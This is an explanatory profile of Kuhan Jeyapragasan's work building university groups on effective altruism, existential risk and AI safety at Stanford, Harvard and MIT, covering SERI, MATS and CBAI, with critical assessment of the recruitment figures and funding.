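# Kuhan Jeyapragasan's work building university groups on existential risk and AI safety

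## From pre-medical student to leader of Stanford's effective altruism group, 2015 to 2021

Kuhan Jeyapragasan, an organiser educated in the US, has spent most of his career building university groups focused on existential risk and AI safety. He took over Stanford University's effective altruism group in 2019, helped start the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) in 2020, and in 2022 co-founded the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which supports AI safety students at Harvard and MIT. Since 2024 his public work has been about US elections and democracy. Almost all the published figures on his Stanford years come from his own posts and a long 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit.

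Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with one's time and money. Its members work on global poverty, animal welfare and existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. They use "community building" to mean recruiting, teaching and supporting people who want to work on EA or its causes.

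Much of that effort goes into universities, largely because of what organisers call the multiplier argument. A full career lasts about 80,000 hours, or forty years of fifty 40-hour weeks. If an organiser can move someone into much more valuable work in far less time than that, that time may do more good than if the organiser had spent it on direct work. The argument depends on counterfactual impact, the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it, so a student who would have found the same career alone adds nothing to the organiser's impact. Jeyapragasan told 80,000 Hours that universities have an unusual concentration of driven and caring people who are still deciding what to do with their lives. Their plans are therefore easier to change, though presumably also more likely to change again.

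### A late start

Jeyapragasan entered Stanford in 2015 intending to become a doctor. During his first year he began to doubt that medicine was the most useful way he could help people. The following summer, with no major in mind, he searched Google for something like "most impactful careers" and found 80,000 Hours. He liked its emphasis on consistency, such as taking seriously the ideas that every human life has equal value and that the suffering of other sentient beings matters too.

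He went to a few meetings of Stanford EA and then largely stayed away for about three years. The members talked quickly and at a high level, while he had read only a career guide and did not know what a randomised controlled trial was. Meetings were on Sunday afternoons, when he often had homework due the next day. He found the discussions interesting but felt they did not help him work out what he should do. Rob Wiblin, his interviewer, had visited the group several times and remembered it as very intelligent and far from typical. Meanwhile, Jeyapragasan spent three summers on research, first in health policy, then in statistics and machine learning, and later concluded that research had not suited him.

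The group had struggled to attract people before. *Stanford EA History and Lessons Learned*, an account of its early days, warned organisers elsewhere to expect very low turnout at first. By 2019 the group had effectively one organiser, Jake McKinnon, and offered a poorly attended weekly discussion and an occasional talk. That year McKinnon began looking for successors and spent much time talking with a few curious newcomers, including Jeyapragasan.

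Jeyapragasan attended a retreat for North American group organisers in place of another member who could not go. The retreat was run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the movement's main support organisation. There he learned of CEA's Community Building Grants, which pay people to organise local groups, and thought that organising on a grant would be a better use of his time than the teaching assistantship he had planned. He had approval by about April 2019, and the grant, for 20 hours a week, began in September. He estimated that he spent about 40 hours a week on effective altruism, including reading and conversation, while studying for his master's degree, but he thought an organiser could get most of the value in 10 to 20 hours.

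It is unclear from the sources when that degree ended. Stanford EA's *Meet the Team* page lists him as "Masters CS '20". Wiblin introduced him as a student from 2015 to 2020, but in the next sentence mentioned six years at Stanford, which would run into 2021.

Over the summer of 2019 he read about strategy and questioned past organisers at Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge. When term began, he sent individual messages and emails and posted on Facebook so that everyone who might be interested in EA from a one-sentence description would know the group existed. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, happened to be speaking on the day of the fair for service societies, and members went round the fair with flyers and cardboard signs.

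In the interview, Jeyapragasan named "heroic responsibility" as the main lesson of these years. He meant that people who really care about an outcome cannot excuse failure by saying that they tried hard or assumed someone better qualified was handling it. He argued that because teachers and parents blame us only to a limited degree, we learn to avoid blame when we should aim for the result. In a student group, this meant thinking, for example, "the fellowship won't happen unless I run it". Wiblin called the attitude somewhat stressful. Jeyapragasan agreed that it was intense and said he did not always live up to it. It suits a volunteer group, where a task is not done unless someone volunteers for it, but it also gives more work to whoever feels most responsible.

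### The method he published in 2021

Jeyapragasan writes as kuhanj on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. In August 2021 he posted a long account there of what he had learned from running the group. His stated goal was to do as much counterfactual good as possible. Since no student group can measure that, he proposed counting highly engaged members instead, meaning people who plan their careers around doing the most good and take an active part in the community. Most of his practical advice follows from this target.

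He advised organisers to attract students by emphasising careers over donations. Many students have little money or feel that they do, and appeals for donations raise awkward questions about who holds wealth and who has the right to decide where it goes. Most students already worry about their careers, and he thought universities advised them badly. When the group advertised its fellowship, mentioning career planning and mentorship brought in the most sign-ups.

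He also preferred weekly programmes with advance reading to single talks and workshops. The group had held weekly discussions and occasional talks for several years without gaining any new committed members, but after it started a fellowship it gained a couple every quarter. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, commented that a single talk could work well if organisers followed it with one-to-one conversations or steered the audience into a longer programme. Jeyapragasan agreed and was already doing something similar. In *Stanford EA has Grown During the Pandemic; Your Group Can Too*, a post of December 2020, he described an introductory presentation for new students, with slides and a written script. It had drawn about 50 people on average over two sessions, and many of them went on to the fellowships.

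One-to-one conversations came next in importance. Nearly all the turning points in his own involvement had been books or conversations of this kind. He wrote that he had understood opportunity cost and expected value as ideas, but their use became vivid to him only when friends kept applying them to actual career choices and to the organisers' limited time.

At that time, newcomers generally started with the introductory fellowship, then moved on to an in-depth fellowship, a "sib-fam" scheme that grouped new members with experienced ones, or a place on the organising team. They went on to reading groups, a career-planning course and more individual conversations, and finally joined the board and ran these programmes themselves. Organisers told people about their next step several times, especially just before deadlines. They were also setting up a contact database to prompt quarterly calls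 to members who had drifted away. The group had a default time and dining hall for lunch each day, which gave everyone an easy way to become friends.

Graduation can empty a student group in a single summer, and Stanford's had nearly collapsed before. Jeyapragasan therefore told organisers to find at least one or two people who would reliably keep the group running for three years or more. He took advice from Yale's organisers that nobody should be sole president in their final year, so that each president would still be there to advise the next. He also used Harvard's syllabus for his first fellowship, nearly copied a London worksheet for his first career workshop, and followed Yale's handover documents for his retreats.

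### The fellowship redesign and the growth of the group

His best-documented change was to the introductory fellowship, a course of weekly readings and discussions for newcomers. At first, the group put all 15 to 20 fellows in one weekly discussion with catered food. One fellow became more involved afterwards, which Jeyapragasan attributed mainly to a friendship with an organiser. He then divided the fellows into small groups with two to five fellows per organiser, and had the most success with three. Attendance improved and more people did the reading. Organisers could answer each fellow's doubts, and they became friends with their fellows. From then on, he reported, 5 to 10 Stanford fellows a quarter expressed interest in getting more involved, and 1 to 3 became highly engaged organisers.

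| | One large section | Small groups |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows per organiser-led discussion | 15 to 20 | 2 to 5 |
| Result | 1 fellow more involved | 5 to 10 interested each quarter, of whom 1 to 3 became organisers |

This before-and-after comparison has no control group, and it omits how many fellows took part in the later rounds, so the recruitment rates can't be compared. One recruit from 15 to 20 fellows is 5 to 7 per cent. One to three organisers from a later intake of 20 would be 5 to 15 per cent, but from an intake of 60 it would be 2 to 5 per cent, no better than the original format. "Expressed interest" is also a weaker result than "became more involved". Other things changed during the same period, as Jeyapragasan gained experience, the organising team grew, and the pandemic pushed the fellowship online in spring 2020. Small groups also need more facilitators, since eighteen fellows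 in threes require six where one had been enough.

The figures show that under the new format the group had a steady supply of new organisers, which it had lacked for years. His explanation is plausible, since the one recruit from the large section had stayed because of a friend. To find out how much of the improvement came from group size, he would have had to run both formats side by side.

Jeyapragasan opened the August 2021 post by saying that a year of work had turned a group with one organiser into one of the largest EA groups in the world. When a reader at another university was impressed by the speed, he corrected the timeline. The first year had mostly produced 5 to 10 highly dedicated core organisers and the beginnings of SERI, and much of the growth came in the second, the academic year 2020 to 2021. He also listed his advantages: the Bay Area, a paid grant, and luck in his co-organisers.

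The December 2020 post is consistent with the later date. By then, kuhanj reported, Stanford EA had about twice as many weekly programmes and active organisers as before the pandemic. He called his grant a privilege that most groups lacked. He also reported that turnout at weekly discussions was poor and that many members never held the one-to-one conversations the group had arranged for them.

His figures allow a rough check on the multiplier argument. In August 2021 he credited the group with taking about ten people from little knowledge of EA to firm dedication to an EA-guided career, and he guessed that perhaps half of its most committed members would not have become so committed without it. Two years of his work at 40 hours a week is about 4,000 hours. If five of the ten would not have changed without the group, each change took about 800 of his hours, or one per cent of an 80,000-hour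 career. That would be an excellent return, but the estimate leaves out every other organiser's hours, relies on his own guess about what the members would have done, and counts students' intentions when few of them had started work.

### Objections from inside the movement

Todd liked most of the August 2021 post but was uneasy that it encouraged members to live together. He wrote that people in shared houses could run into romantic trouble and lose both their friends outside EA and the ability to keep some distance between their work and private lives. Jeyapragasan answered that students normally live with friends, and that the benefits, including closer friendships and seeing how committed people spend their days, usually outweighed the risks. Todd then narrowed his concern to students who lived only with EA members while EA was also their main activity outside their studies. He suggested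 that newcomers might share a house for a year or more to make friends, and that people already deeply involved might do better to live with others. Jeyapragasan did not really answer this concern. In the 2022 interview he said again that living with fellow organisers during the pandemic had motivated him and produced many ideas.

In *Bad omens in current community building*, Theo Hawking (2022) made a more fundamental criticism of the target itself, arguing that some student groups were driving away people the movement badly needed by trying to engage as many newcomers as possible. The argument rests on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A count of highly engaged members leaves out the student who comes to one talk, finds it too much like a sales pitch and tells her friends to stay away.

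Hawking imagined two students at their first fellowship session. Alice disputes the assumptions, and the facilitators thank her and carry on as if she had not spoken. Bob has no plans, would like someone to tell him what to do, and finds the arguments thrilling. An organiser who needs more highly engaged members by the end of the year will spend the next hour with Bob. If many groups make the same choice, the movement slowly fills with people who accept arguments easily, some of whom then recruit the next intake. Hawking offered this as a speculative model, supported by his own experience and a few friends' stories, so it shows one way recruitment can go wrong but not how often it does.

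The description is nonetheless close to what the Stanford group did. Hawking objected to introductory talks read from scripts, and to databases of conversation details that organisers recorded without asking. Jeyapragasan had shared a script for other groups to draw on and was building a contact database, although nothing he wrote suggests that he kept notes on people without their knowledge. More importantly, he had explicitly told organisers to maximise the number of highly engaged members. Hawking allowed that this could be right for AI safety, where one person working full time might be worth more than a hundred sympathetic researchers, but doubted that it held for government, management or entrepreneurship. This exception is relevant to Jeyapragasan's later career, since he came to prefer groups devoted to AI safety alone.

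Wiblin asked Jeyapragasan about the criticism about two weeks after it appeared. Jeyapragasan said much of it resonated with him. He asked for some sympathy for organisers, who are mostly full-time students and cannot master every argument they pass on, and he advised them to admit what they did not know. He wanted members to think rigorously about how to do the most good and then do it, and he did not want organisers to say whatever was most likely to get people working on a particular problem. He still defended paying attention to presentation, saying that whether an argument is true is only part of what changes people's minds, and that they take an idea more seriously when it comes with a next step that excites them.

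This is a convincing answer on honesty. It helps Alice less, because an organiser with a headcount target can be completely honest with her and still spend the afternoon with Bob.

Jeyapragasan told 80,000 Hours that he had made a mistake in trying to make Stanford EA a "factory of impact", with very large programmes and as much outreach as possible. In doing so he had neglected what would have helped its most engaged members, despite his own published advice to put deep engagement ahead of shallow engagement. He now suspected that a small number of people would account for most of the good a group did. He thought organisers should start from the problems they wanted to solve, work out what was holding up progress, and choose their activities accordingly. He regretted serving committed members poorly, while Hawking's regret was about sceptics who had left, but both regrets are reasons not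 to judge a group by how many people it attracts. Jeyapragasan's approach requires much more judgement from a 20-year-old organiser, and outsiders would find it harder to check.

### Evidence on university groups

The best quantitative support for concentrating on places like Stanford comes from a survey that Open Philanthropy, then a leading funder of EA projects, ran in late 2020. About 200 people took part by invitation, most of them involved or interested in work to improve the long-term future. When respondents named the things that had most affected them, EA groups came up more often than any other influence the researchers looked for. University groups accounted for roughly two thirds to three quarters of the impact that respondents credited to groups of all kinds, and the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard together accounted for 40 to 55 per cent of it.

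These figures are weak evidence about Jeyapragasan's own methods. He had been running the group for only a year when the survey opened, and Stanford EA was much older. Open Philanthropy pointed out that the four leading groups were older than many others, and that a fair number of respondents had founded or organised the groups they praised. Selective universities may also admit more people who would have gone into such work anyway.

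Later criticism from people who support student groups has mostly resembled Hawking's. *Potential pitfalls in university EA community building*, the written version of an early 2023 talk, describes an organiser called Zealous Zack, who answers a sceptic with a confident half-truth and moves on to the next person. It also warns that an organiser who is too anxious to please will give time to any cause a member likes, and that one who is too strict will dismiss a thoughtful newcomer for reaching the wrong conclusion. The author, who had almost seven years' experience of university groups, acknowledged that the evidence was anecdotal, and came to think that the warnings had gone too far and had made the author too quiet about the value of the work.

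CEA now centrally provides much of what Jeyapragasan had to borrow from other groups in 2019. It offers university organisers a support programme, funding, retreats and a shared library of resources. In February 2026 CEA reported that engagement with its programmes had grown by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025, after two years of moderate decline. It still counts highly engaged members, as Jeyapragasan did. Their number rose from about 200 to about 275 at the groups in its general support programme, and from 36 to 84 at a smaller set of pilot universities. CEA staff wrote that real-world impact should come before numerical targets. When a reader asked about changes in careers and funding, a newly hired evaluator replied that measuring them was a top priority and that he was still learning how to do so.

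## The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and programmes beyond Stanford, 2020 to 2022

During his first year running Stanford EA, Jeyapragasan also helped set up the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) within the university. It grew out of an existing course and launched on 15 May 2020.

### How SERI began

In the summer of 2017 Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist at Stanford's medical school, emailed Paul Edwards, whom he had never met, and asked whether Edwards wanted to teach a course on preventing human extinction. Edwards, an expert on nuclear war and climate change whom Stanford had just hired, agreed within half an hour, according to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020). They first taught the course in spring 2019. That December, Open Philanthropy recommended a $250,000 grant to Stanford so that they could add student research and a speaker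 series.

In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020), Luby said the course had attracted more interest than he expected. He said someone from effective altruism, "maybe Kuhan", then got in touch, as did Open Philanthropy, and they discussed how to help students who wanted to take these risks seriously. Four partners formed SERI: the university's programme in science, technology and society, which Edwards directed; Stanford Global Health; the local EA community; and the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), a research centre that became SERI's home. Luby and Edwards led SERI, and about 20 undergraduates took part, some from the course and some from Stanford EA.

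Accounts differ on how much credit Jeyapragasan deserves for SERI. Stanford EA says that he and other members founded it. The Stanford Daily called him a "student collaborator", and two days after publication it updated its article to say that he had helped design SERI with others and had not connected the professors with Open Philanthropy's funding. Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a recommendation written for donors, traces SERI to the professors' teaching. Jeyapragasan wrote in 2021 that the students could not have launched it without the faculty directors and Open Philanthropy. Calling him a "co-founder" is therefore fair if it means that he was one of a group of students who designed the initiative with two professors, but misleading if it suggests that he had the original idea or was in overall charge, since the course and the first grant both came before SERI.

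His role grew after he graduated, and by mid-2022 he was SERI's Program Director and its only full-time employee, on Stanford's payroll. The professors taught the course, set the broad strategy and handled administration, while student organisers did most of the remaining work. He told 80,000 Hours that he had asked several senior people in the movement what to do after his degree. He said he was surprised that nearly all recommended full-time community building and liked the idea of SERI in particular.

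Good Ventures' grant record *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* dates Open Philanthropy's main award, $1.5 million over two years, to January 2021. The EA Forum's reference entry of the same name adds $125,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds as of June 2022. On these figures, Open Philanthropy supplied about nine tenths of SERI's funding. Founders Pledge also recommended SERI, but its endorsement adds little independent evidence because it relied on Open Philanthropy's research and had received unrelated grants from Open Philanthropy, which it disclosed.

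### A route into full-time work

In 2020, students who had become convinced that existential risk mattered had no standard list of next steps. Aspiring software engineers, by comparison, can find standard advice on interviews and apply for internships, including some for first- and second-year students. Jeyapragasan told 80,000 Hours that this gap was one of the main reasons for starting SERI's summer programme, which let students try research, meet others with the same interests and get advice from people who had worked on the problems for longer.

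The first summer fellowship ran online for ten weeks, from 22 June to 28 August 2020. Fellows worked with a mentor on a project they had proposed when applying. SERI planned to support 10 to 20 undergraduate projects, with a stipend of $7,500 each. Jeyapragasan told The Stanford Daily that he was very impressed by the applications, which dealt with nuclear policy, bioengineering and, most often, climate change.

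In 2021 SERI opened the programme to people outside Stanford and co-hosted it with researchers at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Jeyapragasan put the number of participants at about 70. He said SERI was running a large majority of the world's internships on existential risk and the long-term future that year, partly because the Oxford institute could not run its own. He credited a student on Stanford EA's board with running much of the programme. Founders Pledge lists projects including a study of the "nuclear hotline" and a forecast of how quickly AI might take off. A third fellowship was due to begin a few weeks after Jeyapragasan's 2022 interview.

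The programme grew from at most 20 projects to about 70 participants in a year, which shows that students wanted it and that SERI could find mentors for them. It is much harder to establish whether it changed their careers. Founders Pledge warned that an undergraduate who became interested through SERI might not be able to do much good for many years, and that SERI would be only one of many influences on them. The same problem affects the earlier estimates for Stanford EA, but it is worse here because people who apply for a ten-week research placement on existential risk are usually interested already.

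SERI held its first online conference on 17 and 18 April 2021. Jeyapragasan reported over 1,000 attendees from more than 50 countries. Speakers included the AI researcher Stuart Russell and Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO who had negotiated the New START nuclear arms treaty. Attendees could message one another and arrange meetings, and SERI sent copies of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, to those who wanted one. Jeyapragasan announced a second conference for 26 and 27 February 2022.

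He defended the two-day conference by pointing to its results, although it seems to go against his earlier advice that student groups should prefer weekly programmes to single events. He said the 2021 conference was a large part of the inspiration for the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative in the UK, and that conversations at it led to a series of talks on careers in US policy. If he was right about Cambridge, that result may matter more than how many people attended.

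The professors' course, THINK 65, "Preventing Human Extinction", remained the most conventional part of SERI. It covers climate change, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend). Students describe a possible threat, then work out how to reduce it. About 100 took the course in 2020. It counted towards a requirement for first-year students, and Jeyapragasan believed that for two years it had the highest enrolment of any course that did so. Luby and Edwards did not treat COVID-19 as an extinction risk. Edwards said that even the large changes in individual behaviour during the pandemic had cut carbon dioxide emissions by only 5 to 8 per cent.

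### Invisible mistakes

Much of this work was for people with no connection to Stanford. Jeyapragasan explained the thinking behind such choices in *Beware Invisible Mistakes*, a May 2022 post. He argued that everyone can see something went wrong when hardly anyone comes to an event, but nobody notices or assigns blame when an organiser never thinks of a better project. The loss is an opportunity cost, the difference between what you did and the best thing you could have done. He gave the example of becoming very good at surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer associated with AIDS, when it would have been better to improve HIV education for people at high risk.

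He took the arithmetic from a post by Thomas Kwa, who treated impact as the product of several factors. If six decisions could each multiply the good someone does by ten, a person who gets five right and overlooks the sixth achieves only a tenth of what was possible, however hard they work. To avoid this, Jeyapragasan regularly asked himself what might be 10 or 1,000 times more valuable than his current work. He also brainstormed lists of possible projects, a habit that he told 80,000 Hours had led to the conference.

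This is useful advice for a student group that repeats last year's programme out of habit. But it favours starting new projects, because nobody can observe the best alternative, and almost any project looks like a mistake next to an imagined one that does ten times as much good. New projects also take attention from existing ones, and he admitted in the same post that he had taken on too much and let people down. He did ask readers to take on only what they could sustain, and one commenter added that people close to burnout are worse at spotting such mistakes.

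### Programmes for other campuses

He had an early chance to apply the idea during the pandemic. Stanford EA had to move its introductory fellowship online in 2020, so its organisers opened it to people anywhere in the world. People joined from Brazil, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates, including students whose universities or cities had no EA group. One term had 300 participants, who would have needed 100 small groups at his preferred ratio of three fellows to an organiser, or 60 at a ratio of five. He remembered it as "pretty chaotic", with facilitators hard to find.

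EA Virtual Programs, CEA's online courses, developed partly from this. In August 2021 Jeyapragasan wrote that Stanford's organisers had run all of CEA's virtual programmes in their first global rounds and had introduced more than 500 people to the main ideas of EA. Stanford EA now says that he and the group's members "incubated" the programme. In 2022 he was more cautious, telling 80,000 Hours that Stanford's decision had been "at least somewhat instrumental" and that Oxford's group had opened its in-depth course to the world in much the same way. This account is easier to defend because it allows for the contributions of both Oxford and CEA.

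Stanford starts about three weeks later than most US universities, so in autumn 2021 several of its organisers spent those weeks at other campuses, including some on the far side of the country. They staffed stalls, gave introductory talks and helped run retreats. They called this the "Stanford EA residency programme", although it had no official status. Jeyapragasan thought it went quite well but said they could have planned it much better.

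He published his reasons that September, arguing that the two months around the start of the academic year mattered more for outreach than all the other months combined. Students and organisers have few deadlines then. First-years are looking for friends and activities, and often keep the ones they find. Fellowships and reading groups close applications early in term, so a student who hears of them in week five has to wait. Most of Stanford EA's highly involved members had joined in the autumn of their first or second year, though this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a group that recruits mostly in autumn will find most of its members then.

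His main example was Stanford's a cappella groups, which advertise to new students before older students return and hold auditions in the first week. Each year they persuade nearly 100 people to spend six or more hours a week on something irrelevant to most of their careers. Jeyapragasan had been one of those recruits. He also pointed to finance firms that recruit interns more than a year ahead because students find it hard to turn down an early offer.

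Both examples show that timing helps groups recruit, but neither shows that it helps students choose well. An early deadline works partly because students commit before they have seen the alternatives, and it would fill a bad club as readily as a good one. Jeyapragasan thought EA groups had more to offer than singers or banks, but he was recommending a method that gets people to decide quickly, even though the movement asks them to think carefully about what to do with their lives.

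The early results from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he helped that autumn, were encouraging. A stall run over two days collected about 40 email addresses an hour. About five students expressed interest in helping to run the group, and one applied for a Community Building Grant. But emails offering strangers one-to-one conversations led to very few meetings. He published these figures within weeks of the events, too soon to know how many people stayed involved.

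Like Jeyapragasan, the Centre for Effective Altruism currently favours outreach around the start of term. Its guide for university organisers, *Framing Outreach*, recommends a push from the week before classes until two weeks into term, and describes this as considerably more effective than later outreach. The guide also advises the best organisers to spend more time building their own and other members' skills than doing outreach, a view similar to the one Jeyapragasan had reached by 2022.

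### The origin of MATS

Stanford EA also credits Jeyapragasan and its members with incubating MATS, now a well-known training programme for AI safety researchers. The name originally stood for ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend.

SERI ran the first version. *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, the December 2021 announcement, describes a six-week trial with Hubinger, an alignment researcher, as the only mentor. Each participant took an existing piece of research, usually a blog post that Hubinger had picked, and wrote a clearer and longer version. He then used the results to decide who would go on to original research. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $195,000 for the first programme to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit collaborating with SERI.

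Ryan Kidd, who now leads MATS, was one of five participants in the pilot. He told the podcast Into AI Safety that all five came from the first AI safety course run by the EA group at the University of Cambridge. SERI members had also helped write that course's curriculum and teach it. According to Kidd, Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop founded the programme. Kidd gave them suggestions for it, and they invited him to help run the next round. Zhang then left to help found another AI safety organisation, Warlop stayed for one more round, and Christian Smith joined Kidd as co-director.

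Kidd does not mention Jeyapragasan in this part of the story, and Jeyapragasan did not mention MATS when he described SERI's programmes for 80,000 Hours in mid-2022. He helped build and run SERI, where MATS began, and it is reasonable to say that SERI "incubated" the programme. But he was not one of MATS's founders by Kidd's account, and Zhang and Warlop deserve most of the credit for starting it.

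MATS soon outgrew SERI. Open Philanthropy recommended just over $1 million for the second cohort, when SERI was still a partner. Two later grants totalling $2.6 million supported a collaboration with AI Safety Support instead. MATS became an independent nonprofit in summer 2024, with about 90 scholars and 40 mentors. For summer 2026 it advertised a 12-week programme in Berkeley and London, offering each participant a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing.

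The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) is still at Stanford and now looks more like an academic research programme. Its website lists the *Proceedings of the 2024 SERI Conference* and a 2026 symposium on emerging technologies and existential risk. According to Luby Lab's *Existential Risks*, SERI's purpose is to host and promote scholarship on threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and extreme climate change. The lab's recent publications include work on how language models might escalate military crises and on how disasters in one area could set off others.

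## AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT, 2022 to 2023

In 2022 Jeyapragasan moved from existential risks in general to AI safety alone. On 2 December he announced the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a nonprofit for students in the Boston area who wanted careers in AI safety. The announcement gives only the first names of CBAI's four founders: Kuhan, Trevor, Xander and Alexandra. They believed that undergraduates and graduate students could quickly start doing valuable work on risks from AI, and that the area needed more offices, advanced programmes, research, events and jobs. People in the movement call this work field building, which is community building for a single field.

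### The student groups

When CBAI became involved, students had already founded the Harvard AI Safety Team, which began in spring 2022 according to The Harvard Crimson. At first, about 15 people from Harvard and MIT met weekly to read alignment papers. That autumn the group expanded into two large organisations, the Harvard team and MIT AI Alignment, which Jeyapragasan helped set up and run.

The organisers reported in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* that more than 230 people applied for the term's introductory fellowship and about 130 enrolled, in 13 reading groups. Each group had about ten fellows, far more than the three per organiser that had worked best for Jeyapragasan at Stanford, but these facilitators knew much more about their subject. All but one had done research on it, and most were PhD students. The groups read the material during their two-hour meetings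 instead of beforehand, which the organisers thought greatly improved comprehension and discussion.

About 60 of the 130 participants were still attending when the organisers wrote. MIT lost many more people than Harvard, perhaps because it started later, had no office and drew fewer groups of friends. Many participants' favourite topic was the recent work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network), but the course reached it only in weeks seven and eight, when many people had already left.

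Jeyapragasan and Trevor Levin organised two retreats. The 85 attendees included guests from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety research nonprofit. Several participants at each retreat said they were now significantly more likely to pursue careers in alignment or related fields. The organisers called the retreats unusually impactful, but they were reporting participants' intentions soon after an exciting weekend.

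In January 2023, CBAI and the student groups planned a machine learning bootcamp, based on Redwood's curriculum, for students interested in safety but with little technical experience. Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* lists two grants from Open Philanthropy that month, totalling $284,629, for bootcamps in Berkeley and Cambridge and a student research programme. By June, Jeyapragasan had helped with two bootcamps and a three-week research programme on AI strategy. He did not say what the strategy programme produced.

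### Funding, departure and CBAI in 2026

Open Philanthropy also funded the student groups through CBAI. The Harvard group received $550,000 in November 2023. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* records $612,470 in December 2023 for MIT AI Alignment's operating costs and office space. The organisers had blamed problems with space for MIT's high dropout rate. Good Ventures lists another $1.17 million for the two groups in October 2024.

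It is unclear when Jeyapragasan left CBAI, but he may have gone before the December grant. In June 2023 he wrote that he had helped set up and run CBAI and the MIT group over the previous year, and by 2024 his public work was on US elections. The people who have run CBAI since 2025 deserve the credit for its work in that period.

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) now trains researchers as well as supporting students. It launched a full-time research fellowship in 2025, ran another in spring 2026 and advertised a third for that summer. The spring fellowship, described in *Apply now CBAI Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety*, offered up to 15 people ten weeks in Harvard Square, with a mentor, housing, an $8,000 stipend and up to $10,000 of computing. Members of the first cohort joined the AI safety organisations Goodfire and Constellation, had papers accepted at leading machine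 learning conferences, or presented their work to policymakers in Washington. CBAI has also advertised for someone to found a fellowship on AI and biosecurity.

These outcomes are encouraging, but CBAI does not say how many fellows achieved them or what those fellows would have done otherwise. Other programs now offer similar training, too. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours, cites an estimate that the field will train about 2,000 research fellows this year.

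### The case for AI safety groups

On 26 June 2023, Jeyapragasan posted *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* ("CB" stands for community building), which drew general lessons from his year in Boston. He assumed that reducing existential risk from AI was probably the most effective way to do good. He therefore argued that people who could build either AI safety groups or EA groups well would generally have more impact building AI safety groups, especially at universities.

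His main evidence came from MIT, where AI safety programmes had received about five times as many applications as EA programmes for similar levels of outreach. The gap was wider among students who had done well in international competitions or had significant research experience, with about two dozen taking part in the AI safety programmes and very few in the EA ones. He believed Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge had seen roughly the same pattern, with slightly lower ratios.

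Graduate students and professors had also engaged much more with AI safety groups, and Jeyapragasan thought the technical content attracted them. That content also helped the organisers, who had to learn the subject and could later move into research. He acknowledged that the AI safety groups he knew had put less emphasis on careful reasoning and truth-seeking than he thought the subject needed.

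Jeyapragasan also argued that people did not need EA-style altruism to work on AI safety. Anecdotally, many, perhaps most, of those working full time on existential risk from AI were not motivated mainly by impartial concern for others or for future generations. A reader asked what else could motivate them, apart from fear for themselves or their families. The Harvard and MIT groups had been appealing to curiosity by presenting alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem. Even so, his tentative impression was that the most involved students asked how they could reduce the risk most, rather than which part of the problem they would enjoy most.

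Jeyapragasan also thought the name mattered, because people would more readily accept spending on offices and organisers' salaries if a group did not present itself as charitable. EA's reputation had also suffered from the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major EA donor, though Jeyapragasan found that this had affected top students' opinions much less than he had expected.

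### How much the applications prove

The AI safety groups advertised on mailing lists for advanced computer science and mathematics classes and asked well-connected students to message their friends. If they attracted more olympiad winners than the EA groups did with "similar levels of outreach", where they recruited may be part of the reason.

Application counts also don't account for people who later drop out, and MIT, where the ratio was highest, had trouble keeping people. If MIT's EA programmes had kept twice as large a share of their applicants as its AI safety programmes did, the lead of five to one would have fallen to two and a half to one, which is still a big difference. He did not publish retention figures for the EA programmes, so the numbers of people who stayed can't be compared.

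Jeyapragasan acknowledged that AI safety groups were too new for anyone to know whether early interest would lead to useful careers, that his samples were small, and that EA groups had a longer record. He also thought strong ethical commitments might sustain a career change better than alarm or amazement at AI would. Many of the people he expected to have the most impact had come to AI through EA, and he thought growing public concern might soon make outreach about AI less necessary.

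Commenters raised some of the same points. One wrote that EA members tend to devote much of their lives to the community and stay for a long time, and that nobody yet knew whether AI safety groups would inspire the same loyalty. Another objected to focusing entirely on one speculative cause, and a third replied that Jeyapragasan was only proposing to shift resources at the margin. An organiser at Carnegie Mellon had seen a lot of interest in AI safety and little overlap between its audience and EA's. If that is typical, few students are choosing between the groups, which compete mainly for organisers and money.

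### Students who join capabilities work

A more serious worry is that the groups might train people who then do capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. Jeyapragasan wrote that alignment writing and field building seemed to have sped up AI progress, potentially by more than they had helped with safety. But he thought AI now attracted so much excitement that a few more capabilities researchers would make little difference. He guessed that field building could be worthwhile even if it produced more than ten median capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, though he was not sure of the number.

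When a reader asked what ratio the groups produced, kuhanj guessed about one median capabilities contribution for every 20 safety contributions, within a range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 50, though he said he didn't "really trust" his numbers. He reasoned that university groups rarely create new interest in AI.

Several commenters thought the guess too favourable. One said they would be surprised if capabilities contributions were as rare as 1 to 20, or even 1 to 10, and that most of the effects would take years to appear. Others knew people who had gone through AI safety programmes and then worked on capabilities because they could not find safety jobs or did not want them. One had heard participants in MATS, the programme that began at SERI, joke that they would have to do the same.

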